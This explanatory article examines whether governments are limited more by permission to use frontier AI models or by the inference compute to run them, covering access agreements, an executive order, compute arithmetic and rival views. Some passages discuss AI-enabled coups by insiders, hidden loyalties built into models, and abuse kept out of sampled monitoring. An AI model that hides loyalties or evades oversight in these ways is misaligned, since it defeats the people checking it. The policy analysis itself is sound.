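# Inference compute as a limit on government use of frontier AI

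## Running a frontier model, and the idea of guaranteed government access

Inference compute is the computing capacity needed to run a trained AI model, including chips, the electricity to power them, and time to use them. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, come from a handful of companies, which use new models internally before the public can. Several proposals would guarantee governments access to frontier models so that the people who run the laboratories are not the only ones who have them. Such a guarantee may grant only permission to use a model, without the hardware to run it. Doing what a laboratory does takes a great deal of hardware, so a government with full permission might still be able to run only a few copies. People who work on the question disagree about how often a lack of hardware is the real obstacle.

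### What it takes to run a model

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters. Inference means running the trained model. Chips load the parameters into memory, take in some text and compute what should come next. They process text in tokens, small units that average about three quarters of an English word. The model generates one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model, with roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. Companies charge by the token, both for text the model reads and for text it writes. An agent, a model that works through a long task in steps, uses far more tokens than a person asking a question, because it keeps rereading its own files and notes.

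The numbers in this example are invented but realistic. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so the file takes up a terabyte of memory. If one chip holds 200 gigabytes, the file alone needs five chips. A server with eight chips has 600 gigabytes left for the temporary data the model stores for each conversation. One server can handle many conversations at once because the chips can read the parameters from memory once and apply them to the next token of every conversation in the batch. If the server produces 4,000 tokens a second in total, and a research agent needs 40 a second to work at a useful pace, one server can run a hundred agents. A thousand servers can run a hundred thousand agents with the same file and the same permission to use it.

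"Copies" of a model usually means these separate streams of work, not duplicates of the file. The owner of a single server can use the model for anything it can do, but only for a small amount of work at once. A job that takes a hundred thousand agents a day would take a hundred agents almost three years, assuming the work can be divided evenly among them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, estimated that one AI project could run between one and ten billion human-equivalent copies by 2030. The estimate depends on the big assumption that each copy needs no more computation than a human brain.

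A case from late 2026 shows that the amount of compute matters with models that already exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and signals intelligence agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. VandeHei does not specify whether that compute would go into training or inference. Either way, someone with access to the same models but only a handful of chips would not have that option.

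### Who gets the chips

A laboratory has four main uses for its chips. It trains new models, which can occupy thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. It runs experiments, mostly smaller training runs that test an idea before the laboratory commits to a large run. It serves paying customers. It also runs its models internally, increasingly as automated research agents, on which the laboratories now spend heavily.

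A laboratory has a fixed number of chips on any given day, so using one for an hour means giving up whatever else the laboratory would have done with it, as well as paying for the electricity. There is some slack, because customer demand drops at night, some chips suit inference better than training, and a company can buy more chips over a year or two. But new data centers have to be built and connected to power, so a laboratory that expects a shortage next month cannot prevent it by ordering chips today.

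A government that wants to run a frontier model on a company's hardware becomes a fifth claimant on that hardware. To give permission, the company mainly has to do legal and security work and accept some loss of control. To provide capacity, it has to give up training progress, revenue or research, and it gives up more with every chip. Companies will probably grant permission more readily than capacity, at least when the arrangement is voluntary.

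The other route is to put the model's parameters on hardware the government controls, for example on a classified network (a government network for secret material, physically separate from the public internet). The laboratory then gives up no chips, but the government needs its own.

### The worry about insiders

The argument for guaranteeing access starts with a concern about the people inside the laboratories. Davidson and colleagues considered AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as cyber offence, weapons design and political strategy. They argued that if everyone had such systems, a small group would still find it hard to seize a country, because others could use theirs to resist. The danger comes from a large gap between the AI a few people have and the AI everyone else has.

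Davidson and colleagues expected that difference to open up both between companies and within them. Training costs keep rising, so fewer projects can stay at the frontier, and once AI can do AI research, the leader may pull away from the rest. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress speeds up, a few months could be an enormous gap. Within a company, executives could demand unmonitored use of the strongest model on the grounds that it makes them more productive, and heads of state could make similar claims. Research agents could replace the human researchers who currently need access to do their jobs and who would notice if something were wrong. Davidson and colleagues also pointed out that senior people, who have a say in where the chips go, could increase their advantage by steering compute to their own projects.

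All of this depends on AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025, as they acknowledged. The encryption episode suggests that AI is now much closer to that level in at least one of the fields they named.

Davidson and colleagues proposed sharing capabilities with several independent parties. Strategic advice should be shared widely, with the public where possible. Cyber capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems. AI research capabilities should go to employees and outside auditors, so that no executive can build hidden loyalties into a model using methods nobody else can detect. Military capabilities should not be shared widely, but several government bodies should oversee them. One objection is that sharing dangerous capabilities helps terrorists and hostile states get hold of them. Davidson and colleagues agreed that some capabilities should be kept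 from the public, but they thought a single holder was the worst arrangement. They argued that even dangerous capabilities should go to trusted bodies such as auditors, government AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature.

They wanted laboratories to tell trusted outsiders who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. They also addressed who holds the compute, though mostly in an appendix. There they wrote that no single team or handful of executives should be far ahead of everyone else in AI research capability, whether the lead comes from better models or from "more compute". For general strategic capabilities, they wanted trusted outsiders to get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. They also raised the possibility that outsiders could share access to a model while a few people hold most of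 the inference compute needed to get the best out of it.

Read literally, that is a demand for parity, which in automated research would mean something like parity in chips. But the sharing recommendations name recipients without giving amounts, reserving part of anyone's data center, or indicating who would pay. To address concentrated inference compute, Davidson and colleagues proposed rules against misuse, with monitoring by several parties. They also suggested requiring more people to sign off on compute-heavy research projects. They clearly saw the gap between access and capacity, but their proposals focused more on preventing its abuse than on closing it.

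### What the US government has now

The United States has made some progress on the access half of this idea. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models for the federal government. Some later coverage, including PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI has agreements with five developers. It announced those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

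The government gets deeper access to frontier models than an ordinary customer does. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. But the announcement gives no figures for chips, tokens or running time, and it includes no commitment from anyone to supply them. Testing on a classified network requires hardware on that network, and NIST did not specify whose it would be.

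Testing is also different from use. The Pentagon has its own agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, that allow their AI models into classified systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). How much an agency can run the models once they are on those systems is a separate matter.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, with the director of the NSA deciding which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before their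 planned release to "other trusted partners". Because those partners get a model before the public does, government access could begin well over a month before public release. Accounts of the order often leave out the partners and describe the period as 30 days before release.

The order falls well short of guaranteeing government access. Developers can decline, because Trump specified that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing. Access is also subject to requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, so a company could presumably let officials examine a model without letting them use it in their work.

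The order does not promise computing capacity. Its closest provision is an instruction to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order sets aside no chips or money to run those tools, and all of it is subject to the availability of appropriations.

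The framework that followed might contain more, but the administration has kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on September 1. Writing on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) complained that officials had described the framework only in general terms. The text was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce the key documents. Outsiders have an index of the withheld records, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on the small blog Bot Mutiny.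 If the framework includes a promise about compute, Congress and the public cannot hold anyone to it without seeing the text.

The European Union is also vague about what access includes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American order with EU law, which gives the EU's AI Office published powers to demand access to models and evaluate them. But the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the phrase.

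In practice, the government probably has more power than these documents grant. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA wants access to "all" models. VandeHei reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This gives the government considerable power over what the laboratories release, but examining and stopping models doesn't require it to run them at anything like a laboratory's scale.

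The most direct response so far to the worry about insiders is a joint commitment on internal controls and independent audits, which six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed with the White House in September 2026. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The commitment aims to have people watch the insiders, whereas guaranteed access would give others the same tools the insiders have.

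### Licences and machines

Suppose an office has ten licences for a piece of software, two machines that can run it, and plenty of staff who know how to use it. Only two people can work at a time. A third machine would let a third person work, but more licences would change nothing. The machines are the binding constraint, meaning the limit that has to be relaxed for more work to get done. If *L* is the number of licences, *M* the number of machines and *S* the number of staff who know the software, the number who can work at once is min(*L*, *M*, *S*). More machines help until there are ten, after which the office needs more licences. If only one employee knew the software, staff would be the binding constraint, and more machines or licences would not help.

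Agreements on model access are licences in this sense. Whether a government has enough computing hardware depends on the task. A small team with 30 days to probe a new model for dangerous cyber skills may have all the chips it can use but too few people who know what to look for. An agency that wants thousands of agents searching federal software for flaws, or a government that wants to check a laboratory's automated research by repeating it, would need far more hardware. Permission to use more models would not provide that hardware.

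## The case that governments lack capacity more than access

On May 26, 2026, OpenAI told the four party leaders in Congress that the US government was short of computing hardware. In the company's letter, Chris Lehane (2026), its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the government's use of frontier models requires hardware that is in a suitable location, ready in time, large enough and secure enough. An access agreement alone doesn't meet any of these conditions.

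Lehane called the missing resource strategic compute, a dedicated, ready supply of chips, data centers, power and technical operators. He compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. He cited press reports of a chip shortage at the spy agencies and described the exception as a supercomputer at Los Alamos that was ready to run an OpenAI model.

His best argument is that models improve in months while new compute takes much longer to field, so defenders may still be preparing for the last jump in capability when the next one arrives. Suppose a much stronger model comes out every four months, and an agency needs two years to fund, build and staff a secure data center. If the agency starts when it first sees a model it needs, six newer generations will have come out by the time the data center opens. Lawyers can renew an access agreement for each generation in weeks, but hardware can keep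 up only if someone orders it before knowing which model it will run. That is feasible because the same chips can run many models, but it means asking Congress to pay for capacity before anyone can point to a specific use.

OpenAI would gain from this, because every secure data center that can run its models is another place to sell their use. If the government pays for the hardware, OpenAI can also serve a large customer without taking chips away from its own research. In the letter, Lehane promoted two of the company's cybersecurity programmes and offered its help, but he didn't say how many chips would be enough. He treated access as important too, writing that cyber defence depends on having both the strongest models and the secure compute to run them. He was worried about foreign adversaries and criminals, not about people inside OpenAI who might misuse its models, so he didn't go as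 far as arguing that a government needs capacity to keep up with a laboratory's insiders.

### From one model to many agents

That longer argument runs roughly like this:

1. What a model does for its user depends on how many copies run, and for how long.
2. Insiders at a laboratory can turn the whole company's chips to one purpose.
3. A government with a few accounts has the same model but very little compute to run it on.
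4. So the government gets only a small fraction of the work done, and can't match or check what the insiders do.

The first step is close to arithmetic. If *C* is the compute available for inference and *c* is the compute one agent needs to work at a given pace, then

agents running at once = *C* / *c*

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in October 2025 how many human workers OpenAI's computing capacity could match. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, for running models. From that and reported usage, it put the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, at around 19 trillion tokens a day. The difficult part was deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that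 of 80 million workers. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

Epoch AI estimated about 7 million AI workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate applies only to tasks the model could already do, and it is now more than a year old. Dividing the same compute by what a human brain is thought to need gives only about 100,000, so any single estimate of the number of AI workers depends mostly on the compute assumed per worker, *c*.

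The comparison between a laboratory and a government is much less sensitive to that assumption. If both run the same model in the same way, *c* is the same for both and cancels out. A laboratory with a hundred times the compute can run a hundred times as many agents, whether that means a hundred million against a million or a thousand against ten. This simplifies by treating compute as a single quantity. Memory and the links between chips also matter for inference, and a November 2026 index listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) compares hardware on both. An agency with old chips could be further behind in inference than in arithmetic speed.

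The step about insiders is weaker as stated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. But OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers, who would notice if it disappeared. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their hardware, so other companies could in principle cut them off. A reader commented on the newsletter ChinaTalk that the top laboratories fix each research team's compute budget in advance and keep those chips busy, so moving compute around is harder than it sounds. Executives can change the budgets, but they would have to take the compute from people already using it.

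But the argument also works with only a small share of the company's chips. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, a leading company in late 2027 uses 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent AIs, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Customers might not notice a diversion of that size. The forecast can also support the opposite conclusion. A government with 1% of that company's compute could run about 170,000 of these AIs, which is a very large staff for most purposes. The government would still be far behind the company, but whether that matters depends on whether it has to keep up with the company or just do its own work.

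### Two users of the same model

Each server in the earlier hypothetical example runs a hundred agents. If a laboratory puts 1,000 servers on a project and an agency has ten, the laboratory gets 100,000 agents and the agency 1,000. A job that takes the laboratory five days then takes the agency 500, or about sixteen months. By then the laboratory will have better models, and the agency's results may be out of date.

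Running an agent is not the same as getting useful work from it. Someone has to decide what it should do and check what it did. If *D* is the number of agents an institution can direct and check, then

useful agents = min(*C* / *c*, *D*)

Say one person can look after 20 agents. The laboratory has 3,000 people on the project and the agency has 100.

| | Laboratory | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Agents the servers can run | 100,000 | 1,000 |
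| Agents the staff can direct and check | 60,000 | 2,000 |
| Useful agents | 60,000 | 1,000 |

The laboratory has a hundred times the agency's compute but gets only sixty times as much useful work from it, because it has too few people to use all its chips. The agency is limited by its chips. Doubling its servers would double its output, but any further increase would also require more staff. If the agency had only 20 people on the project, they could supervise just 400 agents. More than half of its compute would then sit idle, and a guarantee of more would not help until it hired more people.

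Twenty agents per person is an invented figure, and it may be too high for now. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That is about 25 hours, equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each researcher. This is an average across everyone's daily work, so it doesn't limit how many agents the company could assign to a single project. Use also varies widely between people. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

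Checking the agents' work is still a burden. The investor Tunguz noted from OpenAI's figures that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months had needed human intervention. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* suggests that the next economic divide may be a "conversion gap", a difference in how well people, companies and countries turn AI capability into useful work. Lehane's letter has little about that gap beyond counting technical operators as part of strategic compute.

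*D* also depends heavily on the task. A few people can supervise a very large number of agents writing software that has to pass a fixed set of tests, because the tests do most of the checking. But if agents are assessing a foreign leader's intentions, an analyst may have to read every assessment. The case that governments lack capacity more than access is therefore strongest for work that a computer can check, which includes much of cyber defence and AI research.

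### When each task takes more compute

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025), Toby Ord of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative worked out what happens when *c* rises. He revised the paper that October as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Laboratories had long improved their models mainly by using more compute to train them. From late 2024 they also got better results by letting a model use more compute on each task, for example by reasoning at length before it answers.

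Before this change, people expected that the chips used to train a model could run an enormous number of copies of it as soon as training ended. *Counting AGIs* collects several such estimates, including one equivalent to perhaps 100 million people. Ord pointed out that if a model needs a hundred times as much inference per task to match a model that reached the same ability through training alone, the laboratory can run only 1% as many copies. He added that it might be better to think of the same number of copies working a hundred times more slowly, which reduces the work done in a day by the same factor.

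The extra cost slows everyone down, including the insiders. In the example above, the laboratory drops to 1,000 agents and the agency to ten. Ord thought this cost would reduce the impact of the first human-level systems, and that policymakers might see them demonstrated before they transformed society. That should ease concern about a sudden takeover by a few people with a new model.

But it also favours the institution with more chips. Both institutions now have more than enough staff to supervise their agents, so compute is the limit for both, and the laboratory's advantage in useful work rises back from sixtyfold to a hundredfold. If the hardest tasks need 10,000 times the original compute, the laboratory can still run ten agents on them, while the agency can run only one, at a tenth of the normal speed.

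The laboratory could also use its extra compute to improve each agent's work instead of running more agents. Ord's February version offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. By that rule, a laboratory that gave each agent a hundred times the agency's compute would get the performance of a model trained with about 25 times as much. The laboratory's AI would then be more capable in practice, even though both institutions were using the same model file. Ord cautioned that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, so the rule can't hold indefinitely. *Beyond Training* (2026), a later paper on governing AI at the point of use, treats the effect as well established and describes methods of extracting more capability at run time that sometimes use about as much compute as a small training run.

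A shortage of compute can also mislead government testers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a model's measured performance depends on how much compute it gets and how that compute is allocated, and that differences between frontier models are often clearer at high levels of compute. An agency with full access to a model but little compute could test it in good faith and still underestimate what the laboratory can do with it.

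An appendix to Forethought's version shows why access is worth less when inference costs more. Leaving out constant factors, the compute that goes into a model over its lifetime is about

*ND* + *P* + *dNI*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens (not the staff limit above), *P* the compute for further training, *d* the number of tasks and *I* the number of tokens per task. The laboratory pays for the first two terms once, while whoever runs the model pays for the third each time they use it. Raising *I* a hundredfold multiplies the third term by a hundred and leaves *ND* unchanged. Access to a finished model saves a government the cost of training one, but that cost becomes a smaller share of the total as *I* rises.

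Ord argued that someone who steals a model's parameters still has to pay to run it, so it matters less who has the parameters and more who has the inference compute. In the October revision he wrote that this would "somewhat" reduce the value of securing the parameters, a qualification he had left out in February. He also noted an exception for anyone who needs excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as a terrorist looking for one dangerous recipe. The exception also applies to governments, because an agency that wants a single very good answer about a possible weapon can concentrate all its compute on that question, and may not need much.

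### If the inference goes into training

The argument so far concerns inference at deployment, when someone uses the finished model. The argument for capacity is different in Ord's other case, inference during training. A laboratory can have a model reason at great length, then train a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process.

His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. It searched through thousands of possible continuations to find good moves, and the developers trained the next version to predict what the search would choose. After 40 days, the system with search had a rating of 5,185, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without search, its rating was still 3,055, about the level of a professional. Much of the computation done in training had produced skill that took little computation to use.

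Ord was unsure whether this would work as well for language models, and expected laboratories to put inference into both training and deployment. To the extent that it works, a government with modest hardware can get a lot from a finished model, because *c* is low again. Its difficulty would be getting the model at all. Ord warned that laboratories could make large improvements without anyone outside knowing. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, commenting on the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, asked why a laboratory would devote compute to outside customers when it could use it to train a better and cheaper successor.

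In this case, access is scarcer than capacity, at least for ordinary government work. But a government that wanted to repeat a laboratory's automated research, or check it by running the same process, would need compute on roughly the laboratory's scale.

### Who else holds the view

Like OpenAI, Groq holds this view and has something to sell. It makes inference chips, and its *Advancing the American AI Stack* (2025) claims that whoever controls AI compute will shape the century. The claim would be more persuasive from people who don't profit when governments buy hardware.

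Ord is one, although he was writing about AI governance in general and didn't propose that governments acquire chips. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, comes closer in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*. He argued that a country without the infrastructure to develop frontier models gains little from theoretical access to local versions, because it won't have the compute to get results out of them. He had Europe and other places outside the United States and China in mind. The same reasoning applies to an American agency with a model on its classified network and few chips there, but the agency can ask its own government to make domestic companies give it priority, an option those countries may lack.

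In a later essay, *Cut Off*, Leicht answered the common objection that falling prices will solve the problem. The price of any given level of capability falls, so something like today's best model may be very cheap next year, but next year's best model will probably cost more to run than today's. Waiting therefore works only for governments that don't have to keep up with a rival using the best model. Leicht described serving a frontier model as a zero-sum game, in which developers short of chips have to choose among their customers. However, he counted compute as only one of three limits, alongside security restrictions and government control of releases. He also expected new models to reach the US national security agencies first, which makes those agencies the users least likely to lack permission.

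Open-weight models are the clearest test of the argument because anyone can download them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an assessment focused especially on developing countries, concluded that open-source AI can't deliver on its promise without public infrastructure for inference and further training. It recommended shared computing facilities, with development banks helping to pay for them. Access alone plainly isn't enough for the intended beneficiaries, but they are much poorer than the US government, which could buy a great many chips if Congress chose to.

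Other supporters make a broader claim about power between states. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argued that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power. *FP Week in Review 46*, from Faster, Please!, describes a similar focus on compute in the work of Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute. They may be right, but a country can have most of the world's AI chips while its government has very few. The United States is in this position, and the country's chips don't help a government agency that has no claim on them.

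Most of the world's AI chips are also outside the best-known laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had around 20% to 30% of the total at the end of 2025. A government with enough money could rent some of the rest from cloud companies. But it could run a closed frontier model on that hardware only if the laboratory agreed to put the parameters there, so it would still need access.

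## Three rival views of what limits governments

The argument that computing capacity limits government use of AI depends on three assumptions: that an agency could use more chips if it had them, that the shortage won't go away by itself, and that government work needs a lot of computing. Each has been doubted, mostly by people writing about why agencies adopt technology slowly, how fast AI gets cheaper, or other subjects besides OpenAI's letter.

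### Agencies that couldn't use more chips

To use a frontier model, an agency needs legal authority, a contract, security approval, and people who can turn its problems into tasks for the model and judge the results. If any of these is missing, extra chips go unused.

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a report for Forethought, listed scarce technical talent, convoluted procurement, old IT systems and burdensome legal requirements among the usual causes of delay in the US government. Staff also take a risk when they try something new and gain little if it works. Most of these problems predate modern AI, and Vaintrob expected them to persist while technology companies pulled further ahead.

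A year later, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported much the same list from interviews with current and former technologists at eight agencies. Of the AI uses whose stage agencies disclosed, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage. Since the start of 2025, the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. But these figures cover only what agencies can report publicly, and the reported chip shortage was at the spy agencies.

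OpenAI has supplied some evidence for this view. A week after Lehane's letter, the company published a blueprint for federal AI law that counted "secure computing environments" among the government's unique strengths. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the blueprint, Khan (2026) agreed that secure compute is a government asset, but thought the government lacked other things it needs to evaluate frontier models: access to the models, up-to-date methods, the developers' own talent, and workable arrangements for clearances and sharing data. OpenAI's letter and blueprint point Congress towards different shortages, but both can be right, since an agency can have a secure computing site with too few chips in it.

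An agency can also lose permission to use a model after starting work. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to an Anthropic model (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Even with access, a government may be unable to make a model do what it wants. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former technical employee of a frontier laboratory imagined the Pentagon getting Anthropic's latest model without the contract terms the Pentagon had objected to. In that scenario, the model still refuses some military and surveillance tasks because Anthropic trained it to, so running more copies would not get those tasks done.

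The same essay suggests that people may be harder to obtain than hardware. A determined government could take over a working data center within weeks if it had someone able to run it, but it could not take over the know-how of researchers who are free to leave. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) similarly describes AI risk as a public problem in private hands, because the government has the duty to protect the country and the companies have the expertise. It notes that private firms own almost 94% of US computing capacity, but none of its nine main recommendations is for the government to buy chips, although one is to fund CAISI properly.

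The best reply from the capacity side builds on Lehane's point about lead times. A president can restore permission with a signature, but an agency that fixes its legal problems before ordering hardware still has its longest wait ahead. So it can make sense to start acquiring chips even when something else is the binding constraint today.

That works well when agencies lack permission but less well when they lack staff, since they have struggled to hire technical people for decades. Better models may help, because each employee can direct more agents if the agents need less checking. The supply of chips, rather than staff, would then limit how many agents an agency could run.

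A shortage of chips is also hard to distinguish from a failure of procurement. Brookings noted that agencies start preparing their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. An agency that guesses too low ends up short of compute, but the underlying problem is the budget process. More chips would help the agency for a year or two, but then it would probably run short again.

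The clearest test would be to give an agency more chips and see whether it uses them. Without such an experiment, the best evidence is how busy its existing hardware is. The agency needs more chips if its approved machines run close to full and staff have to ration their use, but not if the machines are half idle while projects wait for a lawyer or a security officer. Usage records can still mislead, because low-value jobs can fill a cluster and a short queue may mean that people have stopped asking.

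### Waiting for prices to fall

A government might also do better to wait for costs to fall. Ord argued that AI progress increasingly depends on spending more each time someone uses a model. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed that this can be expensive at first, but estimated that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) later estimated a thirteenfold yearly fall.

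The cost of a given task falls because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, models learn to reach an answer in fewer tokens, and new chips do more for the same money. In Epoch AI's example, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later if the price fell tenfold a year. At that rate, an agency that can afford ten agents of a certain ability today could afford a thousand in two years on the same budget.

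Buying chips early also gets a government less computing power for its money. Epoch AI estimated that AI chips' performance per dollar grows by about 49% a year. At that rate, the same money would buy more than twice as much computing power in two years. Lehane's comparison with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve is weak here, because stored oil is still as good as new oil years later. He did ask for capacity that is "refreshable", which in effect concedes that the government would have to keep replacing it.

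Better software also helps old chips, which weakens this argument. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that improvements in algorithms alone cut the cost of a fixed level of performance about threefold a year. If that continued, and the improvements worked on older hardware, a chip bought today could do about nine times as much of the same work two years from now. It would be worse than newer chips but more useful than when it was new. Waiting to buy also means doing without the chip in the meantime, which matters a great deal if the threat is already here.

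Leicht replied that the best models keep getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated the size of this increase. By their estimate, the price of running the newest models rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer.

Falling prices also don't close the gap between an agency and a laboratory, since both benefit from them. If the laboratory's inference compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the agency's by a factor *b*, then

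gap after *t* years = gap now × (*a* / *b*)<sup>*t*</sup>

If the laboratory triples its compute every year and the agency doubles its own, a hundredfold gap becomes 225-fold after two years, even though the agency has quadrupled its hardware. Doubling every year would be remarkable for a government. Tripling is realistic for a laboratory, since Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, although those figures include training. Companies are building new supply quickly, but they also use most of it, and Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

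In cyber defence, the gap between what defenders and attackers can spend can matter more than the price of tokens. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), Drew Breunig argued that defenders have to spend more tokens finding flaws in a system than attackers will spend trying to break in. If tokens become ten times cheaper, attackers can also buy ten times as many. How much the defender has to spend then depends on the value of a successful attack, which doesn't fall when AI gets cheaper.

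Breunig's rule holds only while more searching keeps turning up more flaws. He based it on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models were still making progress at the largest budget tried. But a given piece of software has a limited number of flaws, and once a defender fixes one, no attacker can use it. Breunig also pointed out that companies relying on the same open-source software can all pay towards checking it. A government wouldn't have to outspend every attacker alone.

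Waiting for prices to fall is therefore sensible for work that stays equally hard from year to year, such as translating documents or processing benefit claims, but it's a poor plan against an opponent who is also buying compute. Tracking an agency's backlog as prices fall could show which kind of work it mostly has. If the backlog clears without new hardware, the shortage was temporary, but if it stays while the agency keeps having to move to the newest model, cheaper tokens aren't solving the problem.

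### How much a government needs

Laboratories use huge amounts of compute because they are trying to build better models. Governments have narrower tasks and may be able to do them with far less compute.

IFP, a Washington think tank, took roughly this approach in an August 2026 report on automated AI research. It had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI, and the report recommended funding of at least $84 million a year. Anthropic spends more than that on compute in a single day, according to Epoch AI's figures. IFP cared more about CAISI's independence and its direct line to senior officials than about its size. It also wanted CAISI to place staff inside the laboratories, where they could watch major research projects without repeating them.

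A rough calculation suggests that testing might take relatively little compute. Suppose CAISI has 30 days to test a new model and wants to make 1,000 attempts at difficult cyber tasks. If each attempt uses 100 million tokens, the budget in the British tests that Breunig described, the total is 100 billion tokens. The server in the earlier example produces 4,000 tokens a second, or about 10 billion in 30 days, so CAISI would need around ten servers, compared with the laboratory's thousand in that example.

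An attempt with Anthropic's Mythos model cost about $12,500 in the British tests, so a thousand attempts would cost $12.5 million. IFP's $84 million would pay for testing six models this way and leave little for staff or anything else. A company might provide the tokens free under a testing agreement, but the government would then be relying on the company's compute again. IFP called its figure a minimum and expected that managing a response to automated research would take substantially more.

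Some government work can also use older models. The former laboratory employee thought they were fine for some military purposes, where reliability matters more than a little extra intelligence, but not for fields such as cyberwarfare and scenario planning, where small advantages quickly add up.

Those who think compute limits governments can answer that the amount a government needs isn't fixed. If a laboratory gives its agents a hundred times as many tokens per task, testers need to use about as many to find out what the agents can do, so the ten servers in the example become a thousand. Monitoring for abuse may also take more compute as a laboratory runs more agents, because there is more to read. Reading only a sample helps, but someone planning a serious abuse would try to keep it out of the sample, and officials placed inside a company see only what its executives let them see.

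Checking also takes little compute in some cases and a lot in others. If a laboratory reports a flaw in some software, an agency can confirm it in minutes by testing it, however many agents it took to find. If the laboratory reports that its new model has no hidden loyalties, the agency has to search for them itself, and a small search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that there are none. Governments would often be in this second position when dealing with insiders they didn't trust.

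Time limits add to the problem, because even modest testing can need many chips if it all has to happen in the same few weeks. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test every frontier model before release but could not block one, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concluded that the testing requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's staffing and tools allowed.

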